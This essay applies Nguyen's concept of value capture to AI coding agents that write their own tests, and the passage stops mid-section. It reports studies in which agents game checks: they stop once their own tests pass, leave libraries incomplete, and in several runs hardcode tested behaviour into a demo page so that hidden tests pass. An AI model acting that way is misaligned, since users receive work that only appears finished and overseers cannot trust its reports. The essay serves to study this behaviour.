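# Value capture by self-set metrics in autonomous AI agents

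## What value capture is, and how AI agents come to set their own metrics

Value capture happens when a simplified version of a value, usually a number, takes over the practical reasoning of someone who cared, or was learning to care, about something richer. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) developed the idea for people and institutions, such as a walker who ends up walking for the step count or a newspaper that ends up chasing page views. The idea may also apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, running in a loop with tools so that it can plan, act and check its work over many steps. Some agents now write the tests they use to check their work, and such an agent may end up working to pass its tests instead of doing the job.

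*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a case that seems to fit. The three Microsoft researchers asked coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original runs on the web framework React. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular, and deliver it as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The researchers told each agent to verify that its components behaved like the original, but let it choose how to do so and decide when the work was done. They held back 222 tests of their own, each checking one thing a user could observe in a browser, such as whether clicking a column header sorts the rows.

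In one run, an agent built on the model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote eleven files of unit tests, which are small checks on single pieces of code. According to its log, the agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided against it, reasoning that the unit tests covered the logic, and stopped there. Its library was genuine, but it passed only 189 of the 222 hidden tests. The 33 failures involved interactive behaviour that the unit tests could not check. This was the best of six runs under the same conditions, and the worst passed 148 tests.

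Here, a metric is any explicit criterion of success, such as a score, a checklist or a test suite. The agent in that run wrote its own unit tests, so they were a self-set metric. A more striking result from the same study concerns tests that the researchers supplied. When the researchers let agents run these 222 tests during the work, eleven of twelve agents did so and scored 221 or 222. But seven of those eleven had written some of the tested behaviour straight into a demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. This result cannot show what happens when an agent works to a criterion it set itself.

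Milder forms of unfinished work are fairly common. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents ended 73.8 percent of work stages with their own tests passing, but hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in only 52.7 percent of those stages. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) describes a pattern of agent-written libraries implementing only the core functions named in the specification, even when the agents were asked for a full-featured library. Neither finding explains why the agents stop where they do.

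The incomplete library alone can't show whether the metric captured the agent in the table case, because it could have come about in two ways. Passing the unit tests may have replaced matching the original table as the agent's goal. Or the agent may still have been trying to match the table but misjudged how much its tests covered, as a hurried programmer might.

### Nguyen's definition

Nguyen gives three conditions, which in close paraphrase run as follows.

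1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or inchoate, or is still developing such values.
2. The agent lives or works in a larger context, often an institution, that presents some value in explicit form. The explicit form is typically simplified, standardized or quantified.
3. The explicit form, without modification, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the domain concerned.

In his shorter version, a person or group takes on an outside value as their own without adapting it to their particular circumstances.

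Nguyen's opening example is a European holiday. A relative of his travelled with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear, and the opera had no comparable measure. The example meets all three conditions. The friends cared about a range of things, the device presented one of those things as a score, and they planned their evenings around that score.

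The second example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how the *US News and World Report* rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants read about a school's mission, talked to people and visited, and they often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education. Schools had different aims, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. After the rankings, most applicants took it for granted that they should get into the "best" school, and they judged which was best only by the rankings. Nguyen treats these students as a clear case of value capture.

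Nguyen is more careful about the schools themselves. A dean who chases the ranking because donations and applications would otherwise collapse may have the same values as before, and Nguyen allows that this could be a case of perverse incentives rather than value capture. He is not entirely consistent, since he later lists universities that put rank above a richer understanding of education as examples of value capture. The distinction matters a good deal for software. A dean under pressure and a dean who believes in the ranking may sign the same documents, and an observer who sees only the documents cannot tell which dean's values have changed.

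Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires that the outside value come ready-made and stay unchanged. If someone learns to love jazz from a friend and over the years comes to hear different things in it, Nguyen does not call that capture, because the person has reworked the value. Capture can be voluntary. People buy Fitbits because they want the motivation, and Nguyen counts willing adoption as well as brainwashing. He also allows that capture may sometimes be worthwhile on balance, comparing it to outsourcing, which trades a close fit for speed and convenience.

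### The forms that capture takes

Value capture can replace a value someone already holds, as when a person who exercised for health comes to care only about body mass index. It can also happen while someone is still working out what to value, if they adopt a ready-made answer that spares them the effort. Nguyen describes such cases as a shortcut. Many of the law school applicants fit this description, since they had no settled idea of a good legal education for the ranking to replace.

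Value capture also varies in depth. In wholesale capture, the agent comes to think of and describe its value in the metric's terms, like someone who entered a career for joy and now says the point is money. In application capture, the agent describes its value as it did before and uses the metric only to judge particular cases. Nguyen's example is an academic who would still say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges an article's success by its citation count and then writes more articles like the highly cited ones.

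He came close to value capture himself. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls that he entered philosophy for its big, strange questions, became obsessed with the rankings of journals and departments, and ended up writing work that bored him. The boredom made him stop and ask what he was doing.

Application capture is the more likely form in AI agents. A coding agent can accurately restate the user's request in its closing message while judging the work only by its own tests. The accurate restatement is weak evidence of capture, though, because an agent that had only overestimated how good its tests were would write the same message.

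### What the definition leaves out

Nguyen excludes two ordinary uses of metrics from value capture. One is controlled use, in which a person adopts a simple target as a stand-in for a fuller aim but still judges the target by that aim. He imagines using a step count to pursue a kind of health that is hard to put into words. After a few months, he asks whether he feels better and moves more easily. He would keep the count if so, drop it if not, and add other goals if the results were mixed. He may think only of steps while walking, but the count is not dominant, because he checks it against his health and would act on the result.

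Using a metric as information is also not value capture. An applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may need the influence that a well-ranked school brings, so she looks at the rankings. But she weighs them against whether a school teaches the work she wants to do, rather than simply picking the highest-ranked school that admits her.

Controlled use of a metric can become capture over time. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and noticed years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. An agent's behavior at a single moment therefore reveals little about capture unless passing its tests and doing its task require different actions.

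Bad results don't determine whether something counts as value capture either. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth compares value capture with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a metric by means that don't serve the aim behind it. Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and a small example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose two things matter, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Someone who can measure only happiness will maximize x and end at about x = 4.25, y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss if they started at x = 3, y = 3, where the true value was 6, but a small gain if they started at x = 2, y = 2, where it was 4.

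Both people pursued the stand-in with the same single-mindedness. If capture means being dominated by a metric, they were equally captured, even though only one of them was worse off. Conversely, a disappointing library doesn't prove that a metric dominated the agent that wrote it.

### Whether the definition reaches beyond people

Nguyen uses "agent" broadly, including groups, though in a footnote he prefers "entity" because some communities hold values collectively without being organized enough to count as a group agent. For example, a philosophy department can let student evaluation scores determine its decisions even while its members agree that they care more about curiosity. He also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's case of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report on how crude it was.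 Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete rewards.

So the definition does not require a single human mind, but it leaves open whether software is covered. Departments and governments consist of people who already value things, and an AI agent may not contain anything that does.

### What an AI agent is made of

A few terms from machine learning are needed to say where a metric could take hold in such a system.

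A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and write code. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output for a given input. The weights change only during training. The context is the text the model can use at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the results of tests it has run. The context is lost when a session ends unless it is saved.

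An agent is a model together with its harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and feeds the results back into the context. The harness affects behaviour enough that Wang and colleagues compare whole configured agents and do not credit the scores to the model alone.

A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The model need not represent the reward or want it. A metric can therefore affect an agent in two ways. It can appear in the agent's context, as when the agent reads that all tests have passed and stops work. It can also shape the weights during training, leaving a tendency that persists when the metric is absent from the context.

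### Three ways an agent sets its own metric

Agents write tests and checklists while they work on a task, but how much of these metrics they set themselves varies. In the run that Ma and colleagues describe, the instructions asked for verification in general terms. The agent chose to use unit tests, decided what they would check, and treated passing them as sufficient.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a method for software that agents extend by themselves, in which the agent writes the content of its metric but controls neither the metric's form nor the grading. After finishing a feature, the agent must write a "test card", a set of instructions that any user could follow to see that the feature works. The agent writes the steps and expected results, but the designers require every step to have an exact command and an exact expected result, and at least one step to confirm that the software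 rejects bad input. A new agent that has not seen the code or the original request then carries out the card. It runs on the weakest model available, because a strong model would work out what the feature was meant to do and so compensate for a bad card.

A different case is a model that generates its own rewards during training. In mathematics or code, the reward usually depends on correct answers or tests from outside. A self-generated reward depends on the model's own outputs or judgments. For example, the training procedure might sample many answers to the same question and reward the most common one, or have the model grade its answers against a list of criteria. In both designs, the developers choose the rule, but the model's outputs determine what the rule rewards in a given case, such as which answer counts as right. The developers, not the model, decide whether its agreement with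 itself is a good sign of truth, and training on the metric then changes the model's weights.

A reward that does not depend on human answers is not necessarily self-generated. The essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to base rewards on quantities from the world, such as cost, error rates, health metrics, exam results and likes, all of which are measured outside the model. Several of these are also metrics that Nguyen worries about people internalizing.

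Agents with persistent memory can carry a criterion from one session to the next. They save notes, tools or procedures, and the harness loads some of these into the context of later sessions. A note might state that a change is finished once the test suite passes. The designers decide whether there is a memory and how later sessions use it, but its content may come from the agent, the user or both, so a saved criterion is self-set only if the agent wrote or chose it. A later session receives the criterion ready-made, often without a record of why it made sense at the time. In that respect, the agent in the later session resembles a person who adopts an off-the-shelf value more than an agent that has just written its own tests.

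### The order of judgment

Any such case is value capture only if the metric displaced an aim, so it helps to ask first whether there was one and whose it was. In the table case, the user clearly wanted a reusable library that behaves like the original. If the agent had no aim of its own and merely produced work that fell short of the user's aim, then the unit tests displaced nothing in the agent, and the case is at most analogous to value capture.

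Nguyen's definition of value capture concerns values that come from outside. In an interview for Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he describes the worry that we "stop choosing and engineering our own scoring systems" and let institutions set them. An agent that writes its own tests seems to do the opposite, although how far the tests are its own is debatable when developers trained it to work that way.

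Dominance comes after that. It requires the agent to keep following the metric where the metric and the aim diverge, with some sign of the divergence available to it. A final report that all tests passed is not enough to show this. The table run only suggests dominance. The agent thought of a check closer to what the user wanted and declined to run it, but the reason it gave, that the unit tests covered the logic, was still about whether the library works.

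Even when a case meets every other condition, a simpler explanation may account for it equally well. The tests may have been poor, the agent may have misread the task, or training may have left it with a habit of stopping when tests pass. For the table run, an overestimate of what unit tests cover is enough to explain everything recorded so far. A follow-up could distinguish this from value capture by showing the agent one column that fails to resize in a browser and seeing whether it reopens the work or points to its passing tests.

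## Does the agent have an aim of its own that a metric could displace?

The user in the table case wanted a library that other programmers could reuse. That aim was the user's, and the user would have had it even if a simple script had done the work. The agent may also have had an aim, if something in its plans or internal states represented a reusable library and steered the work towards it. Training will also have given the agent dispositions, such as a tendency to stop once its tests pass. A disposition can produce the same behaviour as an aim without representing a goal.

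Nguyen's first condition is about the agent's own values. If only the user has an aim, the agent is like a spell checker that accepts "there" for "their", which fails its user but has no aim of its own to displace.

A small experiment shows how easily an observer can confuse a disposition with an aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Fewer than 3 percent of its moves were mistaken, but 75 percent of those went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay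 on one of them, the agent collected the key in about 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. Someone who saw only the detours might conclude that the agent wanted keys. A coding agent's attachment to passing tests could also be a disposition rather than an aim.

Whether an agent has an aim beyond such dispositions depends on what an aim is, and philosophers disagree about that.

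### Aims as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has a desire or an intention if attributing one to it explains its overall behaviour well. The system does not have to be conscious or have an internal part that corresponds to the desire. In the view's favour, people attribute aims to each other this way. They conclude that a colleague wants a project finished from how she behaves, without examining her brain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that if interpretationism is true, there is already some evidence that language models have desires.

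On this view, a coding agent wants a reusable library if assuming that it does predicts its behavior across many situations better than the alternatives do. An agent with this aim would, for instance, repair a part of the library that no test covers. A single run is rarely enough to tell whether an agent has the aim, as the table run showed.

The main worry about interpretationism is that the best explanation of an agent's behaviour may depend on who is explaining it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. An observer who looks at a whole coding session may see an agent trying to build a library, while one who looks at each command may see an agent trying to clear error messages. An interpretationist can reply that only the overall pattern counts, but this helps only when there is enough behaviour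 to favour one pattern.

Behaviour also mixes aims with abilities, because an agent can fail at something it is fully trying to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They tested each model on small skills, such as estimating the height of one block from noisy measurements, and then on larger tasks that needed those skills, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The score is

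GD = (A − R) / (C − R)

where A is the model's average result on the larger task, R is the average result of acting at random, and C is the result the model would get if it fully used the skills it had shown. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.6 cm. Its score is 1.6/2, or 0.8. A clumsy model that does its best can therefore score 1.

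Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro said that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The agent in the table run did much the same when it thought of a browser test and skipped it. But Gemini was stacking blocks and had no test suite to satisfy, so an agent can skip a check it has just thought of without having been captured by a metric.

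The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly, which would make them measure less carefully. A low score could therefore reflect a competing aim, a habit, or the lack of any aim.

### Aims as internal representations

Other accounts require something inside the system that represents the goal and guides action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys the main philosophical theories of representation and argues that large language models meet key conditions of each. It treats a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. Looking inside the system could distinguish two agents that behave identically, one trying to build a library and the other only trying to pass its tests.

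Arghal and colleagues tried this in the grid. They trained probes, small separate programs that extract information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The better probe identified about 70 percent of the grid's cells correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. The researchers then compared the agent's moves with this imprecise decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58 percent on average were right on the decoded map. Many of the errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Similarly, an agent that overestimates its unit tests would be pursuing the user's aim with a mistaken view of its own work.

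But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the agent used the map, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the agent's choices. Replacing them in all layers at once did change its choices, but only at certain other positions. It is therefore still unclear whether the decoded map guides the agent.

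A model can also represent something without aiming at it. The model represents walls, however coarsely, without trying to reach them. To establish that a coding agent aims at reusability, an investigator would have to find a representation of reusability and show that altering it changes what the agent builds. That will be harder than finding a goal square, since reusability has no single location.

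### Aims as products of learning from reward

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, ties agency to a particular history of learning. He contrasts AlexNet, an image classifier, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet received the correct label after each training image, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN received only the score, and its moves changed what it saw next, so it had to learn which moves would raise the score later.

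DQN keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. A move that earns nothing now but leads to a valuable state makes the expression positive, so its estimate rises. Repeated many times, this passes credit back along the sequence of moves that led to the reward.

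For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to produce outputs because they contribute to success over a whole stretch of interaction. His best argument is an analogy with biology. A heart's function is to pump because hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, DQN's goal is to get a high score because its training preserved moves for their contribution to the score. The account explains why DQN seems to be an agent and AlexNet does not.

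A model trained only to predict text is not an agent on this account, because its predictions during training never affected its later inputs. That reason does not apply to a coding model also trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, so such a model could qualify. If it did, it would remain an agent after its weights were frozen, because its actions would still result from that learning.

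However, this sort of goal may be the wrong one for Nguyen's first condition. If developers rewarded the model for passing tests, Butlin's account supports attributing to it the goal of passing tests. A reusable library would never have been the agent's aim, so the tests it wrote for itself could not displace that aim. Butlin also says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he allows that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons, which is a more demanding form of agency. A coding agent that compares two designs before choosing looks similar, though its written comparison may not have determined the choice.

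Because of this emphasis on history, Butlin would deny that a system is an agent if it was trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. That is hard to accept for anyone worried about metrics, because the copy would follow a bad metric just as faithfully as the original. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* raises a different doubt, arguing that developers' use of reinforcement learning for action-like tasks such as games and robotics is only weak evidence that the method produces agent-like thinking.

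### Aims and having something at stake

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves going. A thirsty animal, unlike a river in a drought, goes looking for water. Evolution has also given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill them. A language model has nothing of its own to maintain, and Heylighen holds that its goals come from its users' prompts. His argument addresses why any outcome should be good or bad for the system itself, which prediction and probes leave out.

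If he is right, the table run contained only the user's aim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that literal meaning requires. If so, an agent's closing statement of its aim would not express one. Some accounts also hold that having an aim requires consciousness. On those accounts, the agent has no aim unless the model is conscious, and a well-made library would not show that it is.

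But explaining where values came from does not show that nothing else can have them. An agent could adopt a goal from a prompt as its own, as an employee can take up an employer's project. Nguyen observes that people often get the seeds of their values from parents, teachers and colleagues. He also counts groups as possible victims of capture, though a group such as a philosophy department has no body to keep alive. Heylighen concedes that language models absorb human values from their training text, even without a drive of their own. If an absorbed value affects what an agent builds, a metric could block that effect, whether or not the agent has anything at stake.

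A diagnosis of value capture is a claim about what governs an agent's practical reasoning, so the most useful evidence is a lasting pattern in how the agent acts. Ideally, researchers would also identify an internal state and show that altering it changes that pattern. A reader who thinks that values require consciousness or a stake in what happens should deny that current agents literally undergo value capture, whatever the experiments show.

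### Whether agents have stable values

A metric can displace a value only if the value was there beforehand. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the values that agents show in their work, using 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task puts two values in conflict, and the agent isn't told about the conflict. The values come from 28 systems used in psychology, one of which covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For every task, the researchers prepared two example courses of action, one favouring each value, with checkpoints that an observer could recognise. Psychologists reviewed the tasks, and a language model scored each agent's whole course of action for both values.

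The researchers also gave four models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The values a model favoured in its answers often differed from those it favoured when carrying out the tasks. This makes application capture harder to diagnose, because an agent's stated values and its behaviour may already differ before any metric is introduced.

Changing the harness also changed the results. Across three models and four harnesses, 74 percent of the value scores varied by more than one point, with most scores falling between 2 and 9. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a simple harness to 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

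Dong and colleagues describe these shifts as comparable to the differences between model families. That overstates the effect, because they compare shifts in single values with differences between the models' averages, which naturally vary less. The harness matters a good deal, but so does the model, and models can differ far more on single values than on averages. In the simple harness, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 for authority and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09.

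The researchers then tried to impose a new priority order on five values. An ordinary prompt put an average of 1.3 values in the intended place. The average rose to 3.7 with a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, when each model used its best harness. The researchers tested the prompt only in the simple harness, so some of the skill's advantage may have come from the harness.

If a page of instructions can reorder an agent's values, the agent probably did not hold them firmly, though they could still be its values during a session in that configuration. Because the scores only describe behaviour, we cannot tell from them whether the agent has an aim or a trained disposition, and the study does not identify what causes the patterns. Showing that a self-set metric displaced a value would require first recording how the agent behaves without the metric, and keeping the model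 and harness fixed throughout.

### What a rich aim would look like in a coding agent

Even a stable aim may be too thin for Nguyen's first condition, which calls for values that are "rich, subtle, or inchoate". Reaching a marked square is an aim, but a measure of distance to the square leaves little out. "Build a reusable library" is more promising. For the data table, it implies at least the following:

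- Programmers who import the library get all of the behaviour, with none of it left behind in the demonstration page.
- They can combine features in ways the demonstration never shows, and with far more data.
- People who use a keyboard or a screen reader can work the table.
- The names and options make sense to someone used to Angular, even where the React original did things differently.
- A wrong setting produces an error that helps the programmer find the mistake.
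- New versions do not needlessly break applications that depend on the old one.

A programmer could write tests for several of these, but no test suite determines how to trade one against another, such as how much simplicity to give up for an extra option. Heylighen illustrates the general point with the example of a buyer, who may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and many other things. Even a list of 24 criteria would leave open how to score and weigh them, and people rely on some criteria without being aware of them.

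A model that has read a lot about software can probably write a list like the one above whether or not it will act on it, so asking for one would prove little. A better experiment would give the agent two libraries that pass the same tests, one of which keeps its sorting code in the demonstration page. An agent that understands the aim should prefer the other library and explain why. It should also avoid the same fault in its own work without being told about it. The investigator could then change who the library is for. A prototype to be thrown away next week and a component for hospital records may start from identical tests, but they require different care over errors and later versions.

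A partly formed aim could be seen in how the agent responds to things it did not anticipate. Suppose its plan never mentioned keyboards, and it discovers by chance that the arrow keys do nothing in the table it is building. If it treats this as a defect and fixes it, its working idea of a good table included more than it had written down.

In the table study, most of the agents that ran the researchers' tests left part of the library unused or missing, which is some evidence against such a grasp. Whatever they knew about reusable libraries did not reliably guide their work under those conditions. They might still have recognised the fault if someone had pointed it out, so knowing what an aim involves and having the aim need separate tests.

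### When the metric supplies the first definite aim

Nguyen's first condition also covers an agent that is still developing its values, like the law school applicants who adopt the ranking's priorities instead of working out their own. An AI agent given a vague request could similarly adopt a metric instead of working out what the user wants.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a reporting tool better. The agent reads complaints from the tool's users, some of whom find the reports confusing, others slow, and a few of whom no longer trust the figures. Before deciding what "better" should mean, it writes a benchmark for loading time, and from then on it works only on speed. The benchmark has replaced an unfinished attempt to work out the aim, much as the ranking did for the applicants.

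If the agent had gone straight from the request to the benchmark, it would have had no developing value to cut short, and the metric would have given it an aim it lacked. The user might get the same fast, confusing reports in both cases, so the reports alone are not enough to distinguish them.

An experimenter could repeat the request many times, letting the agent write a benchmark in half the runs and forbidding one in the rest. If the agents without a benchmark formed a fuller idea of a better tool and acted on it, the benchmark probably interrupted a developing aim in the other runs. If they stalled or made scattered changes, there is little reason to think an aim was developing. The experimenter could also withdraw the benchmark partway through a run. An agent that then returned to the complaints about confusing reports would still have the beginnings of an aim, while one that only looked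 for another number to improve would give no sign of having had one.

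## Can a metric the agent wrote itself count as external?

Nguyen's short definition of value capture requires a value that comes from outside the agent. The tests a coding agent writes for itself seem to fail that requirement, no matter how rich its aim was or how firmly the tests govern its work.

A human example avoids the question of whether software has values. Suppose a novelist who wants to finish a good book, and knows she tends to drift, decides to write 1,000 words a day. Nobody suggests the number to her, and she tells nobody about it. A year later she pads her dialogue to reach 1,000, puts off cutting a weak chapter because cutting adds no words, and goes to bed content whenever she has met the quota. Many people would readily call this value capture, but it is less clear that it meets Nguyen's definition.

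### The case for a strict reading

Nguyen's second condition requires a larger context that presents a value in explicit form. In the abstract of Nguyen's paper, the agent enters "a social environment" that presents the value this way. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous in January 2026, he describes someone put in a setting, or near a technology or institution, that presents the simplified version of a value. In all three wordings, something other than the agent supplies the value.

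Nguyen also describes a related phenomenon, "value swamping", in which people help to write the simplified value that later dominates them. In his slightly fictionalized example from his own university, humanities staff who wanted to defend their departments agreed on two targets, 5 percent more posts and 20 percent more people of colour on the faculty. He wanted to push for creative work too, but nobody could track creativity over the years, so they left it out. He treats such cases as distinct from value capture because the people affected took part in setting the targets. If helping to write a metric takes a case out of value capture, writing it alone should too.

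Nguyen excludes the case of someone who adopts a step count as a rule of thumb because she is still guided by her fuller idea of health, not because she chose the metric. The case therefore gives the strict reading less support than it seems to. Other people choose their Fitbits just as freely and end up captured. But none of them decided what the device counts as a step, whereas an agent that writes a test decides what the test checks.

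On the strict reading, the novelist's quota has not captured her, and a coding agent's own tests cannot capture the agent. There are four ways to resist this conclusion. The agent may have borrowed the form of its metric from elsewhere. It may have received the metric from an earlier session or another copy of itself. The metric may have started as a harmless aid but stopped being one. Or the definition may be too narrow. The strength of these replies depends on why it should matter that a metric comes from outside.

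### Tailoring

Nguyen objects to standardized values that resist tailoring, not to all outside values. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people find out which goals suit them by living with a goal for a while and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. Nguyen did this with rock climbing. He was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but began to enjoy himself when he looked for elegant climbs he could do with control. A Fitbit doesn't allow this kind of adjustment, because its wearer can't change how it counts. Nguyen compares the wearer to someone reading a phone's licence agreement, who can only accept or refuse the whole thing.

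A self-written test is not rigid in this way. An agent that notices its tests do not cover the keyboard can add a keyboard test in seconds, and the novelist can decide tomorrow that cutting a bad page counts towards the quota. So the harm Nguyen describes seems to be missing from these cases. This is a serious objection to calling them value capture, and it would remain even if the metric had an outside source.

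However, an author who can tailor a metric may never do so. Nguyen argues that values fit better when people adjust them in the light of experience, so a quota that its author could change but never does will fit no better than one she could not change. His third condition requires only that the metric dominates "in unmodified form", so it can be met even if the author had every chance to modify the metric.

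Rewriting a metric is also not always tailoring. Suppose an agent's test checks that a table scrolls smoothly with 10,000 rows, the test fails, and the agent reduces the number to 100. This fits the test to the job if the user will never load more than 50 rows, but to the agent's own faulty code if the user needs 10,000. The edit is the same either way, so an investigator would have to find out what prompted it.

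Nguyen wants values to fit a person's own character and surroundings, and boredom or dread can alert the person to a bad fit. A coding agent's metric has to fit the user's project, and any warning of a bad fit has to come from outside the metric, such as from a browser or a user's complaint. An agent that looks only at its own tests never learns that they need rewriting, so its freedom to rewrite them is of little use. The result is close to the harm Nguyen describes, but the cause is different, because the Fitbit wearer has no control over the metric.

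### Borrowed forms

The agent in the table case wrote its own unit tests, but it did not invent unit testing or the idea that work is finished when the tests pass. It presumably picked up both from training. People absorb standards in a similar way. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told Nguyen to care about philosophy's rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list.

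An agent that writes its own metric in a borrowed form, such as a unit test, can take on the values built into that form. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from his book *The Score* published by Porchlight, Nguyen argues that people who follow an apparently objective metric are deferring to the values hidden in it. Unit tests favour behaviour that a program can check quickly and with the same result every time, so they rarely cover whether a table is pleasant to use. This suits a large software team, whose members must rely on one another's code without studying it, much as standardized grades suit employers who have never met the student.

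Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied coding agents' use of mocks, which are stand-ins for real components in tests. A programmer testing a shop's checkout might replace the bank's payment service with a mock that always returns "paid". The test then runs fast and gives the same result each time, but it can pass when the checkout would fail with the real bank. They examined about 1.25 million commits, or saved sets of changes, from 2025 in 2,168 public Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had configuration files for coding agents. Agents had written or co-written 48,563 of the commits.

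Agents introduced new mocks in 36 percent of their commits that added or changed tests (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26 percent for other such commits (40,966 of 158,326). Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of project that use agents, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same project. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other contributors, a difference they class as small. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the shares were 27 and 24 percent, and the effect was negligible.

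Agents also seemed to use a narrower range of stand-ins. The kinds include "spies", which record how other code calls them, and "fakes", which are simplified working versions. Hora and Robbes sorted stand-ins by their names in the code. Among projects where agents had added any, 95 percent had agent-added ones named "mock", 33 percent "spy" and 32 percent "fake". For other contributors, the figures were 91, 51 and 57 percent. This is weak evidence because a kind counts as present if it occurs even once in a project, and the other contributors made far more commits, which gave the rarer kinds more chances to appear.

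The study supports a modest version of the claim about borrowed forms. Agents rely on mocks, a stock testing device, somewhat more than other contributors do, and the rates for Claude, Copilot and Cursor, three widely used coding agents, differ by no more than three percentage points. But nearly two thirds of the agents' test commits added no mocks, and people use mocks heavily too. Hora and Robbes did not trace the habit to training data or check whether the mocks were unnecessary. A count of mocks also cannot show whether an agent treated passing tests as proof that its work was done.

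Two of Hora and Robbes's examples suggest that the form also depends on local instructions. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything except the language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks there, two of which seemed to break the rule. Home Assistant tells agents to mock outside services, and 61 of 87 agent test commits added mocks. Two projects are weak evidence, but if agents generally follow such instructions, they are not limited to the form they learned in training. Home Assistant's instructions called for the form, so it came from outside the agent in a much plainer sense.

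Even strong evidence that an agent's metrics take stock forms would not show that they are external, because almost every explicit criterion has a borrowed form. The novelist did not invent word count as a measure of progress. Her word processor displays it, and other writers talk about theirs. If a borrowed form made a metric external, almost no metric would count as self-set, and Nguyen's requirement would exclude almost nothing.

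The reply is stronger when the agent borrows a standard of success as well as a format. "The work is finished when the unit tests pass" is one such standard. Suppose an agent learned it from other people's projects and applies it unchanged to a job whose user cares about behaviour in a browser. An outside value has then entered its reasoning without adaptation, as the definition requires. But the value that captures the agent is the general convention, which it didn't write. The tests it wrote only apply that convention to one job. So this can be literal value capture, but then the agent hasn't set the decisive metric itself.

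### Criteria from earlier sessions and other copies

A session that reads a saved note about when work counts as finished receives that rule ready-made. The memory store could be the "technology" that Nguyen (2026) refers to.

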